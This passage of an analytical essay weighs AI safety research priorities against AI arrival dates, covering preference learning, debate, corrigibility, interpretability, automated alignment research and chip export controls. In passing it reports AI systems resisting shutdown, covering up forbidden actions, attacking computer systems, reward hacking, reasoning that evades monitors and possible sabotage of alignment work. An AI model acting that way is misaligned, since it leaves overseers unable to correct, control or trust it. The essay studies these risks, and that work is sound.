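These ratios still need two adjustments before they apply to a particular person. They must be multiplied by the odds of early against late arrival, which reflect the person's timeline, and divided by *V*, the relative value of the later future, which is 1.3 to 1.6 on MacAskill and Taylor's estimates for 2035. Someone in the second row should work on early arrival unless late arrival is about three times as likely. Someone in the last row should work on late arrival even if early arrival is ten times as likely, because 0.044 × 10 is still less than 1. That person should act on the less likely scenario, as in the first of Cook and Corlouer's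 wagers.

Measuring progress in log odds can hide this. The reply to Yudkowsky accepts, for the sake of argument, that the aim should be to maximise the log odds of survival, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). On that scale, going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%, which can encourage people who expect to lose. For humanity's overall chance of survival, the scale doesn't change which choice is best, because the log odds rise whenever the probability does. But someone who calculated the log odds separately for early and late scenarios and then added them would put far too much effort into the hopeless one.

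The argument for working only on late scenarios also depends on being very confident that early arrival is hopeless. Suppose someone in the last row admits a 10% chance of being wrong about how hard alignment is, and that in this case the chance of avoiding takeover after an early arrival would be 50%. The average of *P* × (1 − *P*) for the early scenario then becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.026, which is 26 times its previous value. The early gain rises from about 1% of the late gain to 29%, and after accounting for neglect it is slightly larger than the late gain. Very few people have grounds to be more than 90% sure how hard an unsolved problem is, so most pessimists should still do substantial work on early arrival.

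A pessimist who chooses to plan for the late scenarios should be careful about adding more hopeful assumptions. If the plan needs late arrival, government cooperation and a new alignment method that works, and each has an independent 20% chance, the chance of getting all three is 0.8%. The curve can justify giving up on a likely scenario in which nothing helps, but it is not evidence that a plan will work in the scenario that remains.

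## What early safety research was still worth after language models arrived

Greenblatt's case for early-focused work depends on a guess about how useful that work will be if advanced AI arrives later, when it may be built differently. AI safety has already been through one such change, so its older work offers a rough test of how much survives. Between about 2014 and 2018, the most impressive AI systems learned to play games by trial and error, and safety researchers had either those systems or no particular system in mind. Few expected programs trained to predict text to take over the field. Lecture slides from Princeton University in 2022 describe early alignment experiments as work on various toy systems, and those about four years later as centred on language models.

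### Methods that only need something to judge

In 2017, researchers usually trained an agent by writing a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a person's judgement. The person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the agent learns to do what the model predicts the person will prefer. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and could teach it a complex new behaviour with about an hour of their time.

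The 2017 method became far more valuable to people building AI after language models arrived. It works outside games, because a person can compare two written answers as easily as two clips, and the same researchers soon applied it to language models. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces the work through a series of papers to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and on to ChatGPT. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large.

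Preference learning's value for safety is harder to judge. *Diary of a Doomer*, whose author helped write a research agenda on reward modelling, which includes preference learning, recalls that most AI researchers took up alignment because it made language models useful. It also describes realising how little these methods did to make AI trustworthy. *What just happened?* makes the harsher charge that safety researchers sped up the race they were worried about. People who thought of their work as alignment research had built much of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

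Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to copy good dialogues. The essay rejects this, citing the InstructGPT result and the erratic early Bing chatbot, which had no preference training. The InstructGPT comparison can't settle the disagreement, because those models were also trained on example answers before preference training. But if the critics are even partly right, a method can transfer completely while its net contribution to safety is small or negative. A funder estimating transfer should count only the part of a project's use that makes AI safer.

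In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed a harder case, in which a person can't tell which of two answers is better. They proposed having two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short arguments before a human judge picks the winner. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can check.

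Irving and colleagues give an example of how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers are below a billion. The judge can't count them all, so the system must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and an opposing system points to that half. They divide it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that would take the judge far too long to solve alone.

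"AI Safety via Debate" proposed debates in ordinary language, but the dialogue programs of 2018 were too weak, so its experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which ones to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four pixels from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Language models removed the obstacle. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had them debate questions about stories that the judges could not read, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate. Irving has continued to develop the theory with others, most recently in a 2026 paper on how little of the judge's time a debate needs. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the original paper never formally analysed the game it proposed, and analyses it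 for superintelligent debaters. Eight years after the original paper, researchers are still working out the basic theory, and the fact that the idea has lasted does not show that anyone can rely on it.

Preference learning and debate both judge a system's outputs. Irving and colleagues pointed out that debate doesn't restrict how the debaters are built, and the same is true of preference learning, which compares two answers. That probably explains much of why both methods survived when the systems changed.

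### Problems that outlived their solutions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and four others published in 2016, mostly supplied questions. It used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might break a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects) or close its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might do badly at tasks its owner has no time to check (scalable oversight), try something dangerous in order to learn (safe exploration), or fail in a building unlike the one where it trained (distributional shift).

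Language models have very little in common with cleaning robots, but several of the same problems reappeared. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) used the list, along with other early work, to define the task of making agents behave as their users intend. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) still cites it. Citations are weak evidence, because authors often cite a founding paper out of courtesy, but recent incidents are better evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These attempted cover-ups closely resemble the example of the robot that closes its eyes.

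Some problems became more relevant again. Reward hacking, for example, mattered less while developers trained language models mainly to imitate text, and more once they began training them by trial and error to finish long tasks. But engineers would probably have noticed a model cheating on its tests even if nobody had described the problem in 2016. The benefit of the early description is the time it saved them, which is much less than the value of all later research on the problem.

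Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, has had less influence on practice. It describes a game between a person who knows their own goals and a robot that doesn't know them. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on those goals, so the robot does best by watching, asking and accepting correction.

A small example shows why such a robot would let itself be switched off. Suppose it is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting without permission is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 5 on average if the person allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the person wants or the person often decides wrongly.

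The argument doesn't mention any particular technology, but it applies only to a machine that weighs possible human wishes in this way. Developers don't build today's language models around an explicit calculation of that kind. The method may still have a future, since Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues used it in 2025 to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft. So far, though, mainly the argument that a machine should be unsure of its goals has carried over, along with the researchers who made that argument. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, went on to lead safety research at Google DeepMind.

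The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, made the most deliberate attempt to do work that would transfer to later AI systems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) explained that little was known about the design of future AI, so MIRI would develop basic concepts and theory likely to be useful whatever the design. Its topics included how an ideal agent should make decisions and how it should reason about a world it is part of.

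MIRI soon moved away from this plan. In *New paper: “Alignment for advanced machine learning systems”* (2016), it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, and expected to divide its time about equally between the two. From 2017 to 2020 it focused on new research that involved much more engineering, but at the end of 2020 its leaders concluded that this research had largely failed. It has since made policy and public communication its top priorities because it no longer expects technical research to succeed in time unless governments intervene (MIRI, 2024).

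However, researchers now study one of MIRI's problems experimentally. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction or shutdown, doesn't deceive its operators, and repairs its safety measures if they break. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later narrowed the problem to building an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to cause or prevent the press. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), any request to shut down can replace the button, the right response may depend on the circumstances, and an agent may encourage people to shut it down if it would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

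By 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had found that some leading language models resist being shut down while a task is unfinished. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test, and it cites both their experiments and the 2015 paper, so the question has lasted eleven years. MIRI's mathematics has had far less influence on how developers train AI, though *What just happened?* describes agent foundations as a promising way to align neural networks.

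MIRI would object to judging early research this way. It considers most research in the field irrelevant to the central difficulties of aligning AI that is smarter than people. If so, the popularity of preference learning is not evidence that it will help with those difficulties. The objection is fair, because the record shows only what was useful for the language models of 2026, and transformative AI may be quite different.

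### How much the record can prove

Five lines of research are a very small sample, and people remember them partly because something came of them. A fair test would start with every safety paper from 2016, including the forgotten ones. Their average value would probably be much lower.

The researchers also influenced which kind of AI became dominant. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, as quoted in *What just happened?*, Amodei said in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Amodei then led the scale-up to GPT-3. Preference learning remained useful after language models arrived partly because the people developing it had helped create those models. A project that has no influence on the design of future AI is less likely to remain useful in this way.

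Counting citations leads to the opposite error, because it misses what early work did for people. Six people wrote *Concrete Problems*. Of these, Amodei now runs Anthropic, Olah co-founded it, Schulman worked on the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, and Christiano later led safety work at the US government's institute. MIRI helped set up an office and other infrastructure for Redwood Research and similar groups, and often sent researchers there. However, it is hard to say how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

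The record also doesn't refute Ord's 2014 nearsightedness argument, because a project can keep all its value and still have been a poor choice if the same work would have taken far less effort later.

Still, the record suggests that the most abstract work is not the safest choice when nobody knows what AI will look like. The work that MIRI designed to be independent of any technology has had less practical use than a method that Christiano and colleagues tested on Atari games. Experimenting on a simple system meant they had to produce something that worked, and the method worked because it required very little of the system. A funder might therefore ask which properties of today's AI a new project needs, rather than how general its theory sounds.

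### Transfer as a yearly rate

If a share *f* of a project's value remains after *T* years, and the loss is steady, the yearly rate is

λ = ln(*f*) / *T*

and the share left after any other number of years *t* is e^(λ*t*). A negative λ means that the work loses value. A line of research whose value doubled in nine years, as preference learning's may have done, would have a λ of about +0.08.

Cook and Corlouer needed such a rate for the spending model described earlier. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Their calculation mistakenly divides by 38 years instead of 28 and gives −0.12 for both ends of the range. The correct values are about −0.16 and −0.04.

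| Share still useful after 28 years | λ | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.16 | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 30% | −0.04 | 81% | 65% | 42% |
| 43% (the rate in their model) | −0.03 | 86% | 74% | 55% |

The rate they chose for the model, −0.03, is more optimistic than either end of their guess about language-model research. This is defensible because their stock of research also includes trained people and work on other subjects, which should last longer. But a funder who pays mainly for experiments on current models should use a faster rate. Their 90% confidence range for the model's rate is −0.2 to −0.01, which means a half-life between 3.5 and 69 years.

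These rates show how far ahead a project can usefully plan. In the invented example near the start, option B, the work that needed time, could never be the better choice if it kept a third or less of its value. A project's value falls to one third in just under seven years at the faster of the two corrected rates, and in almost 26 years at the slower. Two funders who agree on every probability but use different rates could therefore disagree about whether a 2040 arrival should affect their choice.

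Cook and Corlouer's range implies that between 19% and 65% of the value of 2016's safety research survived until 2026. The record of the past decade doesn't show which end is closer to the truth, and reasonable people could defend either. The average may also hide very uneven results. If one of five equally valuable projects doubles in value and the other four each keep a tenth, the five together keep 48% of their original value, most of it in one project. That would favour supporting several different lines of work over trying to pick the most durable one.

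Much of the research on game-playing agents lost its relevance within a short period, when attention moved to language models, so steady decay of a few per cent a year describes it poorly. A better description combines the chance that the method of building AI changes with the share of the work that stays relevant if it does.

Safety research is likely to lose more of its value if AI arrives late, because methods are more likely to have changed by then. If AI arrives in 2029, developers will almost certainly have built it with something close to today's methods. If it arrives in 2045, today's methods have probably run into a limit, and developers have had to find new ones. Suppose the research keeps all its value if methods stay the same and 20% if they change. With a 5% chance of change before an early arrival, it keeps 96% of its value on average. With a 70% chance of change before a late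 arrival, it keeps 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. Someone deciding whether to work for the late scenario needs the 44% figure, because an average over all arrival dates would be too high.

### If the next kind of AI is different

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does, has made one of the most developed cases that current work would transfer poorly. He doubts that language models will lead to AI that can do everything people can. He expects their successor to learn continually from its own experience, guided by built-in rewards that do what hunger, curiosity and social instincts do in people.

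Language models learn from human writing, which makes them easier to align, as MacAskill and Taylor argued, and lets them reason in words that people can read. An AI of the kind Byrnes describes would have neither advantage by default. Its aims would come from its rewards and from what it learned about getting more of them. Reading its reasoning wouldn't work if it didn't reason in words, and neither would training it to play a helpful character from books. The central problem would be finding rewards that lead a learning system to care about people, which very few researchers work on now.

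Some safety methods may lose value even without a new kind of AI. Reading the reasoning that current models write out before they answer is one of the most useful ways to monitor them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These models are the same broad kind of AI as their predecessors, so a method that relies on a feature current models happen to have can start to fail within a year or two.

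Supporters of current work answer Byrnes mainly by arguing that if language models automate AI research, as the AI Futures Project expects them to do in 2027, they will probably design whatever comes next. People will need them to be trustworthy at that point, so work on language models would have been useful before its subject became obsolete. Given the experience of 2017, supporters also argue that methods that only judge outputs should still apply to a brain-like system. Secure computers, tests for dangerous abilities and emergency plans should also remain useful, and researchers can move to a new subject, as nearly everyone did when language models arrived.

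The first answer is strong if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, but weak if it arrives much later. If it still hasn't arrived by 2045, language models probably failed to automate research, or automated it without much result. That is also the case in which Byrnes is most likely to be right. The other answers hold whenever transformative AI arrives, but they support only part of today's research. Experienced researchers would also need time to retrain, and they might have little of it if a brain-like system improved as quickly as Byrnes fears it could.

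Even for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, the evidence that research depends on current designs is mixed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes going back to InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the early research. Almost no neuron in its last layer had a clear meaning. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together and began training second models to separate them.

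Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now blames that tangle mostly on flaws in the old design and weak tools. With the same size and training data, but with ordinary improvements that engineers had made for other reasons, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, examining neurons directly remained useful after the move from images to language, and the more elaborate tools that replaced it were partly a response to the quirks of one old model.

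A change of design could also have the opposite effect. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) briefly discusses Goodfire's results and guesses that some of this work should carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs, perhaps until fully recurrent networks become the norm. Such networks feed their own internal state back into themselves at every step. Nobody yet knows whether their neurons would be as easy to interpret.

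### Anthropic's interpretability team looks 18 months ahead

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together, but that has proved difficult. It now favours research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing what a model is thinking without tracing every mechanism. Anthropic already runs monitors on its models based on tools that translate their internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

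Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well, with experiments to check whether the work is helping.

Lindsey's main reasons for Anthropic's decision concern the present and don't depend on AI arriving soon. Models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and those investigations often depend on learning what a model was thinking when it acted. A team that expected transformative AI in 2045 would face the same incidents in 2027, so much of the new work makes sense on any timeline.

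Work with an early payoff also avoids most of the uncertainty about transfer. At Cook and Corlouer's corrected rates, a project keeps between 78% and 94% of its value over 18 months, compared with 19% to 65% over ten years. The team can then choose its next project knowing what AI looks like in mid-2028. But a complete understanding of neural networks, if it is possible, may take many years of serial work, and a team that always chose 18-month projects would never begin it.

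Others could do the work on full understanding that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have scaled back, and the companies' withdrawal makes it more neglected. Under the 1/*x* rule in Cotton-Barratt's calculation, if their decisions halve the total work done by the time AI arrives, each extra hour from somebody else is worth twice as much. But the extra hours achieve nothing, whenever AI arrives, if networks are too tangled for people and their tools to sort out. If networks are as legible as Cammarata believes, researchers may solve the problem in a few years, soon enough to help in many cases where AI arrives early, as well as when it arrives late. A funder considering this work would therefore learn more by testing Cammarata's claim than by refining a forecast of when AI will arrive.

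## Leaving unfinished theory for AI researchers to complete

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that research that would take people decades, such as a complete account of how neural networks work, can be a good choice even for those who expect advanced AI soon. The three-paragraph post on the forum LessWrong, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, started an argument among alignment researchers, and the AI results of 2026 bear on several of their claims.

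### Why slow research might not need a late arrival

Nesov considers lines of theory that have no prospect of practical use for decades if people have to do all the work. The main examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the subjects of MIRI's early agenda. If advanced AI comes soon, AI will do research too, and somebody has to decide what it should study. It is easier to direct an AI researcher along a line that people have partly worked out than towards an idea nobody has written down, so even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter. Partial progress is therefore worth making even in the last months before AI takes over research.

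Slow research is normally useful only if AI comes late, so choosing it seems to imply a belief in late arrival. Nesov's argument holds even if late arrival is very unlikely. In the earlier example, A yields 10 if AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late, while B, the work that needs time, yields 0 and 12. Nesov disputes that B yields 0 if AI arrives early. Suppose B keeps half its value in that case. It then yields 6, and is the better choice if the probability of late arrival is above 0.33, instead of 0.56. If B keeps more than five sixths of its value, it is better whenever AI arrives, so timelines no longer affect the choice.

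The argument is most convincing if AI automates research well before it transforms society. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, noted that superintelligence could still be far off when something close to general AI arrives, and that making the earlier AI safe might not make the later one safe. AI researchers would then have years to finish the theory, and people would still need it.

Another reply applied the argument to research on ageing, which many people think is pointless for humans to do because they expect AI to solve ageing. Much of that research consists of collecting data on very slow processes. This may be a better case than Nesov's own, because AI can think faster than people but can't make the subjects of a study age faster, so data that somebody starts collecting today will save it time.

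### Who directs the AI

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that unfinished theory is useless unless AI researchers take it up. An AI company's leaders, or an AI they defer to, will decide whether that happens, and they will probably ignore theory they don't respect. Jurkovic therefore advised theorists to build their credibility, develop a widely accepted account of how their research would reduce risk, and prepare to supervise AI researchers. AI may be good at carrying out research for a while before it is good at managing it. During that time, companies would want human experts to manage the research, and would probably choose people with recognisable credentials. Jurkovic also advised leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap.

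John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, thought company leaders would matter little. Wentworth argued that no company had much of a lead, and that outsiders could use AI for their own research agendas as long as one company kept selling access to a model close to the best. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold the computing power, and that once AI can do research, they will probably keep more of that power for themselves and outside projects will fall behind. Teixeira added that finishing a theory sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives even sooner. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research.

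Thane Ruthenis then suggested why every leading company might stop selling its best models. A model that is very useful for cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure, and a model that can run a business might earn more for its owner than for a customer. Ruthenis also thought that if progress accelerated, a 90-day lag behind the leader, which meant little in 2025, could become as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

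In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and confined it to more secure research environments, as it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026). It has since released Astra to the public, so outsiders waited months rather than years for access. That delay is short enough for Wentworth's plan to work today, but it might be too long if research speeds up a great deal.

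### What a head start is worth

Charbel-Raphaël, who also answered Nesov, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that such work is about ten times less useful if AI arrives early. Working on theory also takes time away from current models and policy. The theory might be misguided, and the AI could then pick up bad ideas from it. People who have spent years on theory also have an obvious motive to believe an argument for continuing.

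If B keeps a tenth of its value after an early arrival, it yields 1.2, and the threshold falls only from 0.56 to 0.52. Nesov's argument would then make almost no difference to ordinary projects, but it would make a large difference to an exceptional one that yields 100 after a late arrival. If B were such a project, it would yield 10 after an early arrival, the same as A, so B would be the better choice if late arrival had any probability at all.

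Charbel-Raphaël didn't derive the factor of ten, but an invented example shows how a loss of that size could come about. Suppose people have put 100 researcher-years into a theory without finishing it. The total it needs could be anything from there up to 100,000, with every doubling equally likely, which is the assumption behind Cotton-Barratt's 1/*x* rule. AI then takes over. In the one year before the theory must be ready, it does the work of ten people, *k* times as fast. The chance that it finishes is

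chance of finishing = ln((100 + 10*k*) / 100) / ln(1,000)

up to a maximum of 1. Before AI takes over, people could give the theory a head start, meaning ten more researcher-years of ordinary progress on a problem that AI will work on anyway. Or they could write a clearer statement of the problem, which brings the theory no nearer completion but makes AI 2 percentage points more likely to take it up.

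| Speed-up *k* | Chance that AI finishes, if it takes up the theory | Gain from the head start | Gain from the clearer statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.26 points | 0.03 points |
| 10 | 10% | 0.71 points | 0.20 points |
| 100 | 35% | 0.13 points | 0.69 points |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.014 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 | 2.0 points |

A hundredfold speed-up makes the head start about ten times less valuable, much as Charbel-Raphaël guessed. At ten thousandfold, AI finishes the theory without help, and the ten researcher-years add nothing. The clearer statement becomes more valuable as AI gets faster, because directing a fast researcher to the right problem achieves more than directing a slow one. Nesov and Charbel-Raphaël could both be right, since Nesov was writing mainly about direction and Charbel-Raphaël mainly about progress.

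The weak point is the 2 percentage points, which nobody has measured. An AI fast enough to finish any theory might work through every proposed agenda, or choose among them better than people can. In either case, the clearer statement would also add nothing. If such an AI arrives early, human theory keeps its value mainly when the AI is much better at solving problems than at choosing them.

### Solving problems and choosing them

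AI's ability to solve precisely stated problems is no longer in much doubt. In the summer of 2026, an internal version of Astra solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, so the price of a typical solution is unknown.

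A clear goal isn't always enough for AI to speed up discovery, though. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared long records of discoveries in several fields. The pace of mathematical discovery had clearly changed, but the pace of algorithmic optimisation had not, even though progress there is easy to measure and AI had contributed to some of the recent records. METR called this somewhat of a puzzle.

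People had also stated all of those mathematical problems beforehand. First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, warns that most modern research consists of working out what the question is, as reported in a research roundup from Anthropic (2026). Agent foundations is an extreme case because its researchers still disagree about what a good definition of an agent would look like, so they often have no theorem to give an AI to prove.

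OpenAI's figures on its own research show a similar division. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so better agents account for only part of the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

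OpenAI found in its September figures that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reported that one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. If that researcher is right, the period in which AI can solve problems but can't choose them could be short.

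Evidence from outside the companies is less favourable to AI's judgement. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, something human researchers do more freely. Senior social scientists were the harshest critics, and the models did worst in fields with many competing theories, a description that fits alignment theory fairly well. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "No" based on early results from a new Epoch AI test.

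### AI doing alignment research

AI has begun to do alignment research, but so far mostly on problems where someone has defined success in advance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced teams of Claude agents that propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. Anthropic said it aimed to give the agents well-specified problems so that its human researchers could spend more time on vaguer, riskier bets that need judgement. This is close to the division of labour that Nesov's argument depends on.

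In August, similar agents tried to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. They improved results on all ten without making the models less capable, and their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reported that they closed 85% of the gap in safety on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) explains that these faults suited the experiment because public tests for many of them already existed. It contrasts them with problems like getting an AI to reveal what it knows, where people can't easily tell whether a solution works.

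*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a MATS project, is closer to the theory Nesov had in mind. It treats one person at different times as several players in a game, and studies how they can settle into an outcome that is bad for them. The author already had a toy model of self-sabotage and developed the mathematics of the new work with substantial help from AI. A person clarified an idea, and AI helped extend it within months rather than decades. This single example can't show whether AI would have thought of the question unprompted.

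Producing theory in bulk is now easy. *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively* describes using AI to generate alignment papers very quickly, starting from topics such as advertising by chatbots. The author found that the hard part was picking out the good papers, and still wanted a person involved in choosing them.

### Whether anyone could trust the result

Several people objected to Nesov that an AI able to finish alignment theory might be misaligned. One called Nesov's argument a way for researchers to feel better about what they were already doing. If the AI would sabotage the work, B's payoff when AI arrives early goes back to 0, or below 0 if people rely on a false theory.

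This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to contain serious errors that nobody notices, even without sabotage. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some won't resemble human mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment, developers may discover them by releasing a dangerous AI.

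Errors can also share a cause. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but all depend on the same theory of how AI behaves. Suppose the chance of hidden goals starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would bring it down to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of hidden goals is about 5%. Irving and three co-authors accept that debate between AI systems doesn't yet solve this problem.

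Exact claims are easier to check, as mathematics shows. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written results on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Less exact work can be wrong without anyone finding a faulty line. Carnegie Mellon researchers assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114, and none met all the criteria that scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

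This changes which parts of a theory are worth doing first. One reply to Nesov prioritized finding ways to verify an approach, so that people can safely hand it over, and finding out whether it could work at all. A theorist who follows that advice would start with definitions, worked examples and tests that a correct answer must pass, and leave long proofs until later. If AI comes early, people can use the definitions, examples and tests to direct it and catch its mistakes. If it comes late, the theorist loses little by this order, because proofs are getting easier to produce every year. The chance that AI comes late therefore doesn't affect what to do first, though it still affects whether to work on theory at all.

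Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could replace some of the guesses. Researchers would take the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project that an AI hasn't seen in training, and measure how well the AI continues the project from the middle compared with people. Running the same test without the early notes would measure how much unfinished human work helps.

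## Export controls and slowdowns: policies whose value depends on the arrival date

A government that plans for the wrong AI arrival date can end up worse off than if it had done nothing. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies have had less computing power for AI as a result, which helps the United States stay ahead if transformative AI comes soon. But the rules also gave those companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, even inferior ones, and those sales help fund better chips. If transformative AI comes late, China may by then have a more advanced chip industry than it would have had without the restrictions.

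### What the drafters had in mind

Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired by 2035, because China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. He writes in the same Forethought essay that the White House considered this danger while drafting the rules but was focused on shorter timelines. If that is right, the drafters knowingly accepted that the controls would do harm if AI arrived late in order to gain an advantage if it arrived early.

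Officials' public statements from the time support only part of this account. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. He didn't say when the United States would no longer need that lead. An official could also want such a lead for ordinary military reasons, without having any view about transformative AI.

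Jenkins, who was under secretary of state for arms control in the same administration, still defends the controls on those grounds in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026). Jenkins places them in a long tradition of controls on weapons and military equipment, and argues that they are worth keeping even when they cost American companies sales. This case doesn't depend on when AI arrives. But Ord's worry applies to it just as much, since a strong Chinese chip industry in 2035 would be as useful to China's armed forces as to its AI companies.

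### The gap in chips and the gap in models

China's chip makers were slow to fill the gap at first. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, but warned that China was catching up quickly.

The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than one would expect from the gap in chips. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the computing power behind the best models grew fourfold a year and nothing else mattered, a country with seven times as much of it would be about 1.4 years ahead. Chinese companies have presumably made up some of the difference by using better methods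 and by training on the answers of American models. One commenter on the post thinks that American companies have now made such copying much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a large loophole in the controls that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres outside China. The new rule also requires licences for five more countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are likely to be diverted, and it makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign chip factories.

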